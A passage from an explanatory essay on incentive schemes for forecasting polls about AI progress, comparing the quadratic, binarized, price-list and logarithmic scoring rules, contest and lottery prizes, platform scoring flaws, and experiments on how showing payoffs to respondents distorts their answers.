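4. She wins $10 if the computer's number is greater than her squared error, and nothing if it isn't.

If the computer picks 0.31, for example, she wins if robot taxis reached 1% and loses if they fell short. Before the draw, her chance of winning is 96% if they reached 1% and 36% if they fell short. Since she believes there is an 80% chance they reached it, her overall chance of winning is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%. Reporting 74% would lower it to about 83.6%, and reporting 100% would lower it to 80%.

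These are the expected payments from the quadratic rule, turned into chances. But the driver now ends up with either $10 or nothing, so she can't give up a little of the higher payment to raise the lower one. However much she dislikes risk, her best option is to maximise her chance of the prize by reporting 80%. Hossain and Okui show that this also holds under several theories in which people don't simply maximise expected utility, provided they prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one.

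The binarized scoring rule has done well in direct comparisons with the quadratic rule. Hossain and Okui's working paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), describes an experiment with 153 students at Hokkaido University. The students saw how many of the 100 balls in an urn were red, blue and black, and reported the probability that a ball drawn from it would have a particular colour. After ten rounds of practice, each student answered for money once under each rule. Their answers were closer to the true probability under the binarized rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) got the same result in a near replication in which each person used only one of the rules. They also found that risk-averse people distorted their answers under the quadratic rule, as the theory predicts.

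Hossain and Okui cite contrary evidence from an earlier experiment by Reinhard Selten and colleagues, in which paying people in lottery tickets failed to make them neutral towards risk and worked much worse than paying them in money. In the urn experiments, respondents could read the chances off the screen. The results show that the binarized rule distorts a known probability less, but a forecaster of AI progress has to come up with a probability first. The whole argument also depends on respondents understanding the offer, which is far from certain.

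The binarized rule also has a practical drawback. Even if the true chance is 80% and the driver reports it honestly, she has a 16% chance of getting nothing. With $10 at stake, an organiser may reasonably decide that risk aversion is too small a problem to justify leaving careful forecasters unpaid. The case for the rule is much stronger with a $100 prize.

### The price list

In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a different method, originally meant to find out how much something is worth to a person. The organiser could offer the driver a ticket that pays $10 if robot taxis reach 1% of trips and ask for the lowest sum she would take instead. A computer then picks a sum at random. If it is higher than hers, she gets that sum, and otherwise she keeps the ticket. She has no reason to bluff, because her answer affects whether she sells the ticket but not how much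 she gets for it.

But her price depends on her attitude to risk as well as her belief. With the square-root utility function, she would accept $6.40 for the ticket, and an organiser who divided by $10 would conclude that she believes 64%. The solution is again to replace sums of money with chances of a fixed prize. One way to do it is to give her a list of 100 choices:

| Row | Option A | Option B |
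|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 if robot taxis reach 1% | a 1% chance of $10 |
| 2 | $10 if robot taxis reach 1% | a 2% chance of $10 |
| … | … | … |
| 100 | $10 if robot taxis reach 1% | a 100% chance of $10 |

Since she thinks the probability is 80%, she prefers option A in rows 1 to 79, has no preference in row 80 and prefers option B from row 81 onwards. In practice she can report 80%, and the organiser fills in the list for her. A computer then selects one row at random, and she gets what she chose there. If it selects row 65, she gets $10 only if robot taxis reach 1%. If it selects row 90, she gets a 90% chance of $10, whether or not robot taxis reach 1%.

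Suppose she claims to believe 90%. In rows 81 to 90 she would then get option A, which she thinks has an 80% chance of paying, even though option B has a better chance. Nothing changes in the other rows. On average the lie costs her about 5 cents, half as much as a ten-point lie under the quadratic or binarized rule with the same $10, so the price list gives her a weaker incentive to be honest.

Healy still prefers the price list on theoretical grounds, because the driver only has to choose the option she likes better in each row. Under the binarized rule, she has to combine her own uncertainty about robot taxis with the computer's random draw to see that honesty is best. An experimental comparison, *In search of good probability assessors*, also favoured the price list approach, which it calls matching probabilities. The method performed best on calibration and discrimination and gave consistent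 answers across tasks.

Laboratory experiments usually settle within the hour, but polls about AI take longer, so the timing of payments can distort the answers. Option B doesn't depend on robot taxis, so the organiser could pay it immediately, whereas option A has to wait until early 2028. If the organiser does this and the driver values $10 in 2028 as much as $9 today, she will switch to option B at 72% instead of 80%, and the organiser will mistake her impatience for doubt. The organiser should therefore pay both options on the same date.

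### Logarithmic scores and rare events

The logarithmic rule pays according to the natural logarithm of the probability a respondent gave to the outcome that occurred. An organiser might pay $10 + $4 × ln(that probability). If the driver reports 80%, she gets $9.11 if the event happens, because ln 0.8 is about −0.22, and $3.56 if it doesn't, because ln 0.2 is about −1.61.

Her expected payment is $10 + $4 × [p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)]. As r rises, the bracketed part changes at a rate of p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r). This rate is positive when r is below p, zero when r = p and negative when r is above p, so the rule is proper.

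The main attraction of the logarithmic rule is that it penalizes errors in small probabilities more heavily. Suppose a respondent thinks a catastrophe has a 1% chance but reports 0.1%. With $10 at stake, this lowers her expected payment under the quadratic rule by less than a tenth of a cent, although her report is wrong by a factor of ten. Under the logarithmic rule above, it lowers her expected payment by almost 6 cents. This matters for a tournament like the XPT, which asked about threats to humanity's survival.

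The logarithmic rule also produces large penalties. A respondent who reports 0.1% would owe $17.63 if the event happened, and one who reports 0% would owe an infinite amount. To ensure that nobody who reports 0.1% or more owes money, the organiser would have to raise the basic payment from $10 to about $28. Nearly everyone who gave a rare event a low probability would then collect almost the full $28.

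Setting a minimum payment of zero is cheaper, but Schlag and colleagues point out that the rule is then no longer strictly proper. With this minimum, someone who believes 95% can expect $9.50 under the $10 version from reporting 100%, but about $9.31 from reporting 95%. The minimum removes the incentive to report honestly for near-certain beliefs, where an organiser would most want to use the logarithmic rule.

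### Scores for quantities

LEAP uses the Brier score for probabilities, but many of its questions ask for a quantity, such as a benchmark score or the share of work hours that AI assists. It scores quantile forecasts for these questions with the lopsided penalty described earlier. The same reasoning holds for any quantile α. If the penalty is 1 − α for every point too high and α for every point too low, a respondent minimizes her expected penalty by giving the answer that she thinks has a probability α of being too high.

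An organiser can turn the penalty into money by paying, say, $10 minus 10 cents per penalty point. The three FrontierMath answers that incurred 10.5 points in the earlier example would earn $8.95.

The proportional rule at the start makes the penalty proportional to the error, just as the quantile score does for the middle quantile, so it rewards respondents for giving their median. This is sensible for work hours. But the outcome of a yes-or-no question can only be 1 or 0, so if the driver thinks a 1 has an 80% chance, her median is 1, and the rule rewards her for answering 1 instead of 0.8. Squaring the error rewards the mean, which here is 0.8.

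The difference between mean and median also matters when an organiser asks for a single best guess. LEAP scores such guesses by squared error. One of its questions asked what percentage of its expert panellists would agree, by the end of 2030, that hallucination is a serious limitation of AI. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 60% chance that 10% of them will agree and a 40% chance that 60% will. Her median is 10%, but under LEAP's rule she should answer 30%, her mean, even though she is sure the result won't be 30%. An organiser should tell respondents which kind of best guess will earn the most.

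Murphy and colleagues adjust scores for differences in difficulty and scale between questions before calculating LEAP's prizes. They acknowledge that honesty may no longer be the best strategy for respondents if prizes don't rise in proportion to accuracy, for instance when top performers get large prizes.

### Hedging between paid questions

Each of these rules rewards honesty on a single question, but when a poll pays for several, a risk-averse respondent has a reason to consider them together. In LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, respondents give probabilities for three dates, and a solution that counts by 2027 also counts by 2030 and 2040. If an organiser put $10 on each date, the three payments would tend to rise and fall together. Respondents would treat them more like a single $30 stake, so risk aversion would affect their answers more.

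A respondent can also use one answer to insure against a low payment on another. Suppose the driver's survey has a second $10 question, about whether there will be more human ride-hailing drivers at the end of 2027 than at the start. She thinks there is a 50% chance, but she is sure that there will be more if robot taxis fall short of 1%. An honest 50% would earn her $7.50 either way. If she answers 52%, she gets about $7.70 if the number of drivers rises and $7.30 if it doesn't. She gets the extra 20 cents whenever the robot-taxi question pays her only $3.60. If she has square-root utility over her total pay and reports 80% on robot taxis, 52% is her best answer. Correcting that answer for the usual pull towards 50% would move it even further from her true belief.

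Two points is not much, and few respondents would bother to work it out. In his review, Healy lists one experiment that found no hedging across tasks and another, by Armantier and Treich, that found very little. Still, a simple precaution is to pay for only one question, chosen at random after everyone has answered. Armantier and Treich did this with their 30 dice events. Since a respondent never receives two payments, she can't use one to make up for the other.

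The precaution weakens the incentive on each question. If a poll has ten questions and pays up to $10 for one of them, a ten-point lie on any single question costs only 1 cent on average. Raising the stake to $100 brings the cost back to 10 cents. But under the quadratic rule, the driver would then receive either $96 or $36 if the organiser selected the robot-taxi question, so she would have more reason to play safe. The binarized rule is a good choice here because neither hedging nor risk aversion would give her a reason to shade her answers. If she believed 80% on every question, paying for one random question with a $100 prize would cost the organiser $84 on average, the same as ten quadratic payments of up to $10.

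The random choice doesn't help if respondents can bet on the same event elsewhere. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract for 60 cents that pays $1 if robot taxis reach 1% of trips. Armantier and Treich's theory implies that a risk-averse respondent who can buy as many of these contracts as she likes should bet on her belief in the market and use her poll answer to reduce her risk. Under the quadratic rule, if she buys some contracts but doesn't reach her spending limit, her best report is exactly the market price, 60%, whether she believes the probability is 70% or 80%.

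In one experiment, people who bet more on an event gave more biased reports, as the theory predicted, though the effects weren't always the predicted size. Prediction markets now cover many events an AI poll might ask about, so an organiser should check for a market before paying for a question, and ask respondents whether they have money in it.

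## Paying everyone or paying only the winners

An organiser with 50 respondents and $500 could offer each up to $10 under the quadratic rule. But that would mean 50 separate payments, many for only a few dollars, so the organiser might prefer to give the whole $500 to the most accurate respondent. According to Witkowski and colleagues, one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments, costs less to administer and sometimes avoids legal complications. Even Metaculus, a large forecasting site, no longer pays tournament prizes below $50 and gives that money to forecasters with higher scores, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

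A respondent who competes for the $500 tries to beat everyone else's score rather than maximize her own expected score. Suppose all 50 respondents believe an event has a 70% chance, and those who tie for the best score share the prize. If everyone is honest, everyone ties and gets $10. If one respondent reports 100% while the others report 70%, she wins the whole prize whenever the event happens, so she can expect 0.7 × $500 = $350, which is 35 times as much. Reporting 71% would win just as often.

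The others can work this out too. If all 50 report 100%, they tie again, and anyone who switches to a lower number has a 30% chance of winning alone. Nobody can gain by changing her answer once 35 respondents report 100% and 15 report 0%. Each of the 35 then has a 70% chance of a 1/35 share, and each of the 15 has a 30% chance of a 1/15 share. Both chances are worth $10 on average.

Real respondents are unlikely to split in exactly this way, but if they did, the average answer would still be 70%, although nobody reported that number, and the median would be 100%. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. So a contest may be good enough for an organiser who only needs an average, but not for one who wants to know what each person believes.

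Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied a milder case, in which two forecasters earn a proper score but also care about beating each other. They found that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%, which can make well-calibrated people look overconfident. Risk aversion has the opposite effect under the quadratic rule, so if an organiser combines accuracy payments with a prize for the winner, it is hard to predict which way the answers will be biased.

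Some people do exploit contests in this way. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

### Incentives on forecasting platforms

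Most contests have more than one question and competitors who disagree, so exaggeration helps less than it did in the example with 50 respondents. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a perfect forecaster in a tournament with 30 rivals and five questions about quantities. When she was honest, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much more than the roughly 10% expected from luck alone. Distorting her forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. After about ten questions, distorting one helped much less. But a poll about AI can easily have only five settled questions when the organiser wants to award the prize.

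Sempere and Lawsen also proved that a scoring rule used on several platforms was not proper, even for a forecaster who ignored her rivals. Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell let forecasters update their answers while a question was open. The platforms averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores and multiplied the average by the share of the question's open period during which she had a forecast standing. If the event happened early, the question closed early, and the share was calculated only up to that date.

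Suppose there is a 10% chance that a minister will resign in two weeks' time, and no chance that he will resign later in the year. A forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and 0% after that. If he resigns, those two weeks are the question's whole life, and her penalty is (1 − r)². If he stays, the question runs for 52 weeks, so her error in the first two counts for only 1/26 as much. Her expected penalty is

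0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × r²/26.

If she believes 10%, answering 10% gives an expected penalty of 0.081, while her best answer, 74%, gives 0.026. Treating the first two weeks as 2/52 of the score in both cases fixes this, because both parts of the penalty then shrink by the same factor and her best answer becomes 10%.

Many questions about AI have this form, since a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can close as soon as it happens. A survey that takes one answer from each person avoids the problem. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) also avoids it, by basing its prizes on the forecasts standing on 17 January.

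Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the issue during an earlier government-funded tournament, but the other participants voted against a correction. The company's private platform for superforecasters uses a proper rule. However, the scoring rules in Good Judgment Open's FAQ, dated August 2023, still multiply scores by the participation rate and don't adjust for early closing. CSET-Foretell became INFER, which was renamed the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024. The programme has since ended, leaving only an archive in which forecasters are still ranked by relative Brier score.

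Metaculus handles early closing correctly, but Sempere and Lawsen criticised it for rewarding only the top few places. Since March 2024, it has instead made each forecaster's share of the pool proportional to the square of her total points, which measure how much better she did than the others. A forecaster with a negative total gets nothing. In Sylvain's example in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 earn $762, $190 and $48 from a pool of $1,000.

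Metaculus decided against dividing the prize money in simple proportion to points because that spread it too thinly. Under its pre-2024 formula, the best forecaster took an average of 41% of the pool. Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, calculated that the new formula would have cut this to 21% in the same tournaments.

Squaring still rewards some gambling. When Metaculus divides the pool, a guaranteed 10 points counts as 100, but an even chance of 20 points or none counts as 200 on average. Luck largely evens out over many independent questions, which shrinks this advantage, so Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" for large tournaments. But forecasters still earn points by beating other people, which gives them a reason to keep useful information to themselves. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she had begun to comment less for this reason, especially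 in tournaments with cash prizes.

### A bonus for the top half

Some prizes go to everyone above a certain rank. For example, the Social Science Prediction Platform pays a $300 bonus to panellists in the top half for accuracy. Its terms don't specify how it measures accuracy, but suppose it adds up Brier scores. Suppose also that one question remains and that nearly everyone, including the person at the cut-off, will answer 70%.

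Dana is 0.10 ahead of the cut-off for the top half, who each get a $300 bonus. She believes the event has a 40% chance, but the others answer 70%. If she answers 40% and the event happens, her Brier score on the question will be 0.36 while the others get 0.09, and she will drop out of the top half. Answering honestly therefore gives her a 40% chance of losing $300, which costs her $120 on average. If she answers 70% like the others, she is certain to keep her bonus.

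Evan is 0.10 behind the cut-off and agrees with the consensus of 70%. If he answers 70%, he can't catch up. If he answers 60% and the event doesn't happen, he gets 0.36 while the others get 0.49, and he overtakes them. This gives him a 30% chance of the bonus, worth $90. Exaggerating upwards wouldn't help, since even 100% would gain him only 0.09 if the event happened. If he were just 0.05 behind, he should answer 85%, which would give him a 70% chance.

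The bonus therefore pushes people just above the cut-off toward the consensus and people just below it away. Anyone far from the cut-off has little reason to misreport, but also little financial reason to work hard on an answer. If the top half earn a bonus, many panellists are ahead and have a reason to stay close to the consensus, while a single prize leaves nearly everyone behind, with a reason to risk a more extreme answer.

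Panellists on the Social Science Prediction Platform probably can't follow their ranking this closely, and luck matters less over a year of surveys than on one question. But someone who is confident of being better than average could still play safe from the start.

Panellists need to complete only 80% of the surveys, so they can also improve their ranking by skipping questions if the platform averages Brier scores over the questions each person answers. Sempere and Lawsen proved that a forecaster with an average of 0.16 should then skip every question on which she thinks the probability is between 20% and 80%, even if her estimate is exactly right. At 50%, her expected score is 0.25, which would make her average worse. The organiser can prevent this by requiring answers to all questions, or by scoring skipped questions as if the respondent had given the median answer.

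### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that if the winner depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes, reporting honestly cannot always be strictly the best strategy. They therefore propose a lottery in which more accurate forecasters have a better chance of winning. For example, the driver, a passenger and a mechanic might compete for one prize on the robot-taxi question.

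1. The driver reports 80%, the passenger 60% and the mechanic 20%.
2. After settlement, the organiser gives each person a score of 1 minus the Brier score.
3. Each person starts with a one-third chance of winning. The organiser adds a third of the difference between that person's score and the average score of the other two.
4. A computer draws the winner using these chances.

If robot taxis reach 1%, the driver scores 0.96 and the other two score 0.84 and 0.36, which average 0.60. A third of the difference between her score and that average is 0.12, so her chance of winning rises from 33.3% to 45.3%.

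| Respondent | Report | Chance of the prize if it happens | Chance of the prize if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 80% | 45.3% | 18.7% |
| Passenger | 60% | 39.3% | 32.7% |
| Mechanic | 20% | 15.3% | 48.7% |

The driver believes 80%, so she puts her overall chance at 0.8 × 45.3% + 0.2 × 18.7% = 40%. If she reported 100%, that chance would fall to 38.7%. Her report affects her own score, which comes from a proper rule, but not the average that the organiser subtracts. Reporting her true belief therefore gives her the best chance of winning whatever the others report, even if she thinks they know more than she does. As under the binarized rule, her attitude to risk doesn't matter. But the guarantee assumes she only wants to win the prize. If she also wants to top a published ranking, she again has a reason to exaggerate.

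A simpler lottery, in which each person's chance of winning is her score divided by the total of all scores, would not work. Each point would add more to her chance when the total was low, which tends to happen when the outcome surprises everyone. Respondents would therefore overstate the probability of the less likely outcome.

The lottery rewards skill only weakly. With n respondents, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a group of 50 even a perfect forecaster has at most a 4% chance. Realistic advantages are much smaller. Suppose the true probability is 80%, the driver reports 80% and the other 49 respondents report 60%. Her chance of winning is 2.08%, compared with just under 2% for each of the others. With a $500 prize, misreporting by ten points costs her 10 cents on average, the same as under the quadratic rule with $10 at stake. The lottery saves the organiser money on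 transfers but gives respondents no stronger incentive to be honest.

For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win, but this can take a very large number of questions. If every question were like the one above, the driver would need about 240,000 of them before her expected lead over any one rival was twice its standard deviation, a common threshold for ruling out luck. She would need only 64 if the organiser added up the scores instead.

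This version also guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only if respondents think the outcomes of the questions are independent. That is a poor assumption for AI milestones, since a surprisingly high score on FrontierMath would make most people more optimistic about the Millennium Prize Problems. The organiser can keep honesty optimal for related questions by holding the lottery on one question picked at random, but the limit of 2/n then applies again.

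*WOMAC* (2025) describes another way to reduce the role of luck. The organiser averages the forecasts of the experts who came closest to the outcomes, and scores everyone against that average. An expert who reasonably gave an event 6% then loses little if it happens, provided the average is close to that, say 4%. However, this method makes the incentives harder to analyse.

An organiser who can afford 50 transfers doesn't need a lottery. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, base each person's payment on the difference between her score and the others' average score, and suggest this for surveys with a fixed budget. In a group of 50, the organiser could pay each person $10 × (1 + her score − the others' average score). The payments always add up to $500, and each is between $0 and $20. This is probably the better choice for a small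 poll, although risk aversion can again affect the answers because the payments vary.

### The prizes in LEAP

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that LEAP's accuracy prizes could reward dishonesty if the top performers get large sums. How serious this is depends on how steeply the prizes rise with rank and how much the panellists disagree.

In the example with 50 respondents, one extra point was enough to win because everyone else gave the same answer. LEAP's experts disagree much more. Disagreement between them accounts for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. To finish first, a panellist would usually have to be bolder than most of the panel, not just one point above the others. A few such forecasts would barely move the medians LEAP reports, but they could make experts look more divided than they are.

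Many of LEAP's questions ask for quantities, and a contest on such questions can reward a guess that differs slightly from everyone else's. Witkowski and colleagues give an example that applies equally well to a benchmark. Suppose three people think every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the closest guess wins. If all three guess 50, each has a one-third chance of winning. If one of them guesses 49 instead, she wins whenever the score is below 49.5, which is almost half the time. If she guessed 0, she would win only a quarter of the time.

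LEAP could measure the effect by randomly splitting its panel in two. One half would compete for prizes, and the other would share a pool of the same size in proportion to accuracy. If the prizes distort probabilities as Lichtendahl and Winkler predict, the half competing for them should give more answers near 0% and 100% and look more overconfident once the questions resolve.

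## How much to pay and how much to explain

Under the quadratic rule with a bonus of S, a respondent who believes p but reports r loses S(r − p)² on average. With a $1 bonus, a 20-point misreport costs 4 cents, so in a small-stake poll honesty is often worth only a few cents. The loss is proportional to the bonus. The amounts for a respondent who believes 80% are as follows.

| Most the organiser pays | Expected payment for an honest 80% | Cost of a 10-point misreport | Cost of a 20-point misreport | Gain over answering 50% |
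|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.84 | $0.01 | $0.04 | $0.09 |
| $10 | $8.40 | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.90 |
| $100 | $84.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 | $9.00 |

Most of the organiser's money does not encourage honest answers. An organiser who offers $100 can expect to pay a respondent $84 if she reports her true belief and $80 if her answer is 20 points away from it.

Four cents may be enough to get an honest answer from a respondent who has a number in mind and no reason to hide it, but she would probably give one for nothing. It will outweigh only a weak wish to make a point, and it will hardly ever cover the time spent on research. Suppose a respondent values her time at $12 an hour, starts at 50%, and expects ten minutes of reading to move her to either 80% or 20%. The reading costs her $2 of time and raises her expected payment by 9% of S, so it is worthwhile only if S is more than about $22.

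LEAP's experts would need a much larger stake. They get $166.67 for a survey that took the median expert 44 minutes, or about $227 an hour. At that rate, ten minutes of extra reading is worth $38, and the stake on a single question would have to be about $420 to justify it. An expert who does the reading for less does it out of interest or professional pride.

### What forecasting polls pay

Polls differ a great deal in how they divide the money between a flat fee and a stake.

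| Poll | Flat fee | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP | $166.67 a survey for experts, $83.33 for superforecasters, $8 for members of the public | Prizes for accuracy |
| Earlier AI Impacts surveys | A payment for taking part | None |
| Social Science Prediction Platform panel | $200 for a six-month stage | $300 for panellists in the top half for accuracy |
| ACX/Metaculus contest for 2027 | None | $10,000 for the best forecasters |

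A LEAP expert who completes one survey a month earns $2,000 a year. The money may well make experts feel they owe the organisers some effort, but they don't lose any of it if they answer carelessly or dishonestly.

Turning the fee into a stake wouldn't achieve much either. A member of the public gets $8 for five or six questions. If LEAP paid the whole $8 for accuracy under the quadratic rule, S would be $1.60 on each of five questions, and a 20-point misreport would cost about 6 cents. To create that small incentive, LEAP would have to replace a guaranteed $8 with an uncertain and usually smaller sum, and some respondents would leave.

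### When respondents see the payoffs

If the penalty for a misreport is so small, a lot depends on how respondents interpret the offer. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this by asking people to report probabilities they had just been given.

Their participants were students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a student saw a red urn and a blue urn and read the chance that the computer would select the red one, such as eight in ten. The student then reported how likely red was, under the binarized rule with an $8 prize. Repeating the stated chance gave the student the best chance of winning the prize, so the researchers counted every other answer as a false report.

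All the students read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. Groups of about 60 differed in what else they learned about the payment.

| What students learned about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning for any answer they considered | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator that worked out the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
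| A verbal description of the rule, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Showing students the payoffs nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Only 15% of the students who saw the payoffs gave the right number in all ten rounds, compared with half of those who got no details. False reports were off by 17 points on average, and many erred toward 50%. When the true chance wasn't 50%, 28.3% of the answers from students who saw the payoffs were either 50% or between 50% and the true chance, compared with 5.8% of the answers from students who got no details.

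The payoffs may explain why. Suppose the chance of red is 80%. The screen shows a student that if she answers 70% instead of 80%, her chance of winning the $8 prize falls from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and rises from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Giving up 5 points to gain 15 looks attractive, although it lowers her overall chance from 84% to 83% because red is four times as likely as blue. That costs her 8 cents on average if the answer counts for payment. Only two of each student's 30 answers counted, so the average cost of the mistake was about half a cent. One student explained afterwards that an answer of 50% gave a 75% chance of the $8 anyway.

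The temptation to report a less extreme probability grows as people become more certain, which is a problem for polls about rare events. Someone who believes 99% and reports 89% raises her chance of winning from 2% to 21% in the unlikely case, and lowers it by only about one percentage point in the likely case.

Risk aversion doesn't explain the pull toward 50%. It shouldn't matter under the binarized rule, and the students' choices in separate gambles didn't predict who would misreport. Poor arithmetic explains some of it, because the calculator reduced the number of false reports and removed the pull. Danz and colleagues looked at the false reports that students made with the payoffs in view when the chance wasn't 50%. They attribute about a quarter to trouble combining the two chances and 37% to something else about the incentives. The remaining 38% would probably have occurred anyway,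 for example because students misunderstood the task.

They also tested the incentives without asking about beliefs. They offered 162 people a choice of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, with the same chances of winning as under the binarized rule, and told them how likely the red ticket in the pair was to count. When that chance was 20%, half of them chose a pair that corresponded to an answer closer to 50%. At most 30% chose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. Nobody had told these participants which choice was best, and the incentives alone were not enough to lead them to it.

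The quadratic rule has the same problem as the binarized rule. When Danz and colleagues repeated the test online with the quadratic rule, false reports rose from 25.6% without the payoff figures to 39.2% with them. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a later review of such experiments, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest answers.

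There is less evidence from other researchers. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull toward the middle. This makes a mistake in the analysis unlikely, but it can't show whether other people would behave like the Pittsburgh students. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment that could have tested this, but recruited only eight of the 140 people he hoped to get at a conference.

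### What this means for polls

Respondents to a poll about AI have to form a belief before they can report it. The Pittsburgh students began each round by reporting a chance they had been told, but they then saw balls drawn from the selected urn and gave an updated probability, which also required them to form a belief. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and certainty, students who saw the payoffs answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for students without those details. So the pull toward 50% also appears when respondents have to work out the probability themselves.

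Showing the payoffs can also mislead an organiser who only wants to compare groups. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which men were more confident than women about winning a contest in adding numbers. Among students who didn't see the payoffs, men put their chance of finishing first out of four about 15 points higher than women with the same performance. Among students who did see them, the gap was 4 points, small enough to be due to chance. Without the payoffs, the men's stated beliefs were further from the middle, so they had more room to move towards it. An organiser who shows the payoffs to experts and members of the public might wrongly conclude that the two groups agree about AI.

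In a repeated panel, respondents will learn about the payoffs whatever the organiser does, because they see what each answer paid once the question is settled. Danz and colleagues gave 60 students no details of the payoffs at the start, but told them after each round the chance of winning that their answers had earned. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

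They present this as further evidence of the pull toward 50%, but when the chance wasn't 50%, most of the increase was in false reports toward the nearer extreme, 0% or 100%. Those rose from 15.4% to 27.5% of answers, while false reports toward 50% rose from 3.1% to 8.7%. This may be because students saw the chance of winning only for the urn that the computer had selected, and a more extreme answer would usually have raised that chance. Two rounds supply few answers, so the shift could be noise. But members of a panel like LEAP also see only the score for what happened, so an organiser should check whether their answers become more extreme as questions settle.

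### Paid answers against unpaid ones

All the Pittsburgh students in the urn experiment had money at stake, so we can't tell whether the honest ones were honest because of the prize or would have repeated the number on the screen for a flat fee. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) compared the two kinds of payment with 470 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

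Everyone who finished the survey got $1.50. Its probability questions came in five parts, and a flat-fee group received another 20 cents for each part. The other two groups, one under the binarized rule and one under the price-list method, could win 40 cents for each part, depending on one randomly chosen answer. Both groups read a description of their rule and a statement that accurate answers gave them the best chance of the bonus, but they didn't see the payoffs for particular answers.

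These stakes were tiny. The first part had five questions about physical events such as the roll of a die. Under the binarized rule, a 20-point misreport on one of these questions cost a participant about a third of a cent on average. At the survey's average pay of $11.44 an hour, participants earned that much in about a second.

| | Flat fee | Binarized rule | Price list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for the survey | 703 seconds | 907 seconds | 880 seconds |
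| Questions about the payment answered correctly at the first attempt | 72% | 73% | 47% |
| Difficulty of the instructions, from 1 to 5 | 2.43 | 2.96 | 3.60 |
| Exactly right answers about physical events | 59.5% | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| Average error on those events | 11.3 points | 11.3 points | 12.8 points |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The groups answered different questions about the payment, but the difficulty ratings also suggest that people found the price list harder than the binarized rule. This surprised Burdea and Woon, who had expected to favour the price list, and it differs from the ranking by Charness and colleagues, who rate the binarized rule as more complex.

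Participants under the binarized rule spent over three minutes longer on the survey than those with a flat fee, mostly because they had more instructions to read. They won about 35 cents more in bonuses, which didn't make up for the extra time. I estimate from the averages that the flat fee paid about $12.80 an hour and the binarized rule about $11.30.

Skill with numbers mattered far more than payment. Participants who had done badly on earlier probability questions were about 43 percentage points less likely to get the physical events exactly right. Paying for accuracy seemed to help people without a college degree, whose accuracy rose to about the level of graduates who were paid a flat fee.

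The binarized rule made more difference when people had to work out what they thought. In another part of the survey, participants answered questions such as whether more Americans work in coal than in solar power. Holding attention, numeracy and education constant, those under the binarized rule answered exactly 50% about 8.5 percentage points less often than those on a flat fee. They were also 8.8 points more likely to be on the right side of 50%. If they had guessed instead of answering 50%, about half their guesses would have been on the right side, a gain of some 4 points. The larger gain suggests that they put some thought into their answers, although the margin of error is too wide to rule out luck.

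Burdea and Woon suspect that many people answer 50% because they haven't thought about the question, and that the chance of a bonus gets some of them to think. That would also explain why the binarized rule led people away from 50% online and toward it in Pittsburgh. The online participants knew accuracy could earn them money but didn't see a table of payoffs, so they had a reason to think and no obvious way to hedge. An experiment could test this by varying both the stake and whether participants see the payoff table.

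A later study by the same researchers and a colleague is less favourable to payment. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) again compared the binarized rule and the price list with simply asking people for their beliefs. Both took more time and effort than simply asking, and neither clearly improved accuracy. Errors were systematically larger under the binarized rule than with simple asking. According to 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, being good with numbers helped people under the price list but not under the binarized rule.

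This result is a serious warning about complicated instructions. But the experiment used events with known probabilities, where more thought helps only with the calculation, so it doesn't show whether a stake would make someone think harder about an AI milestone.

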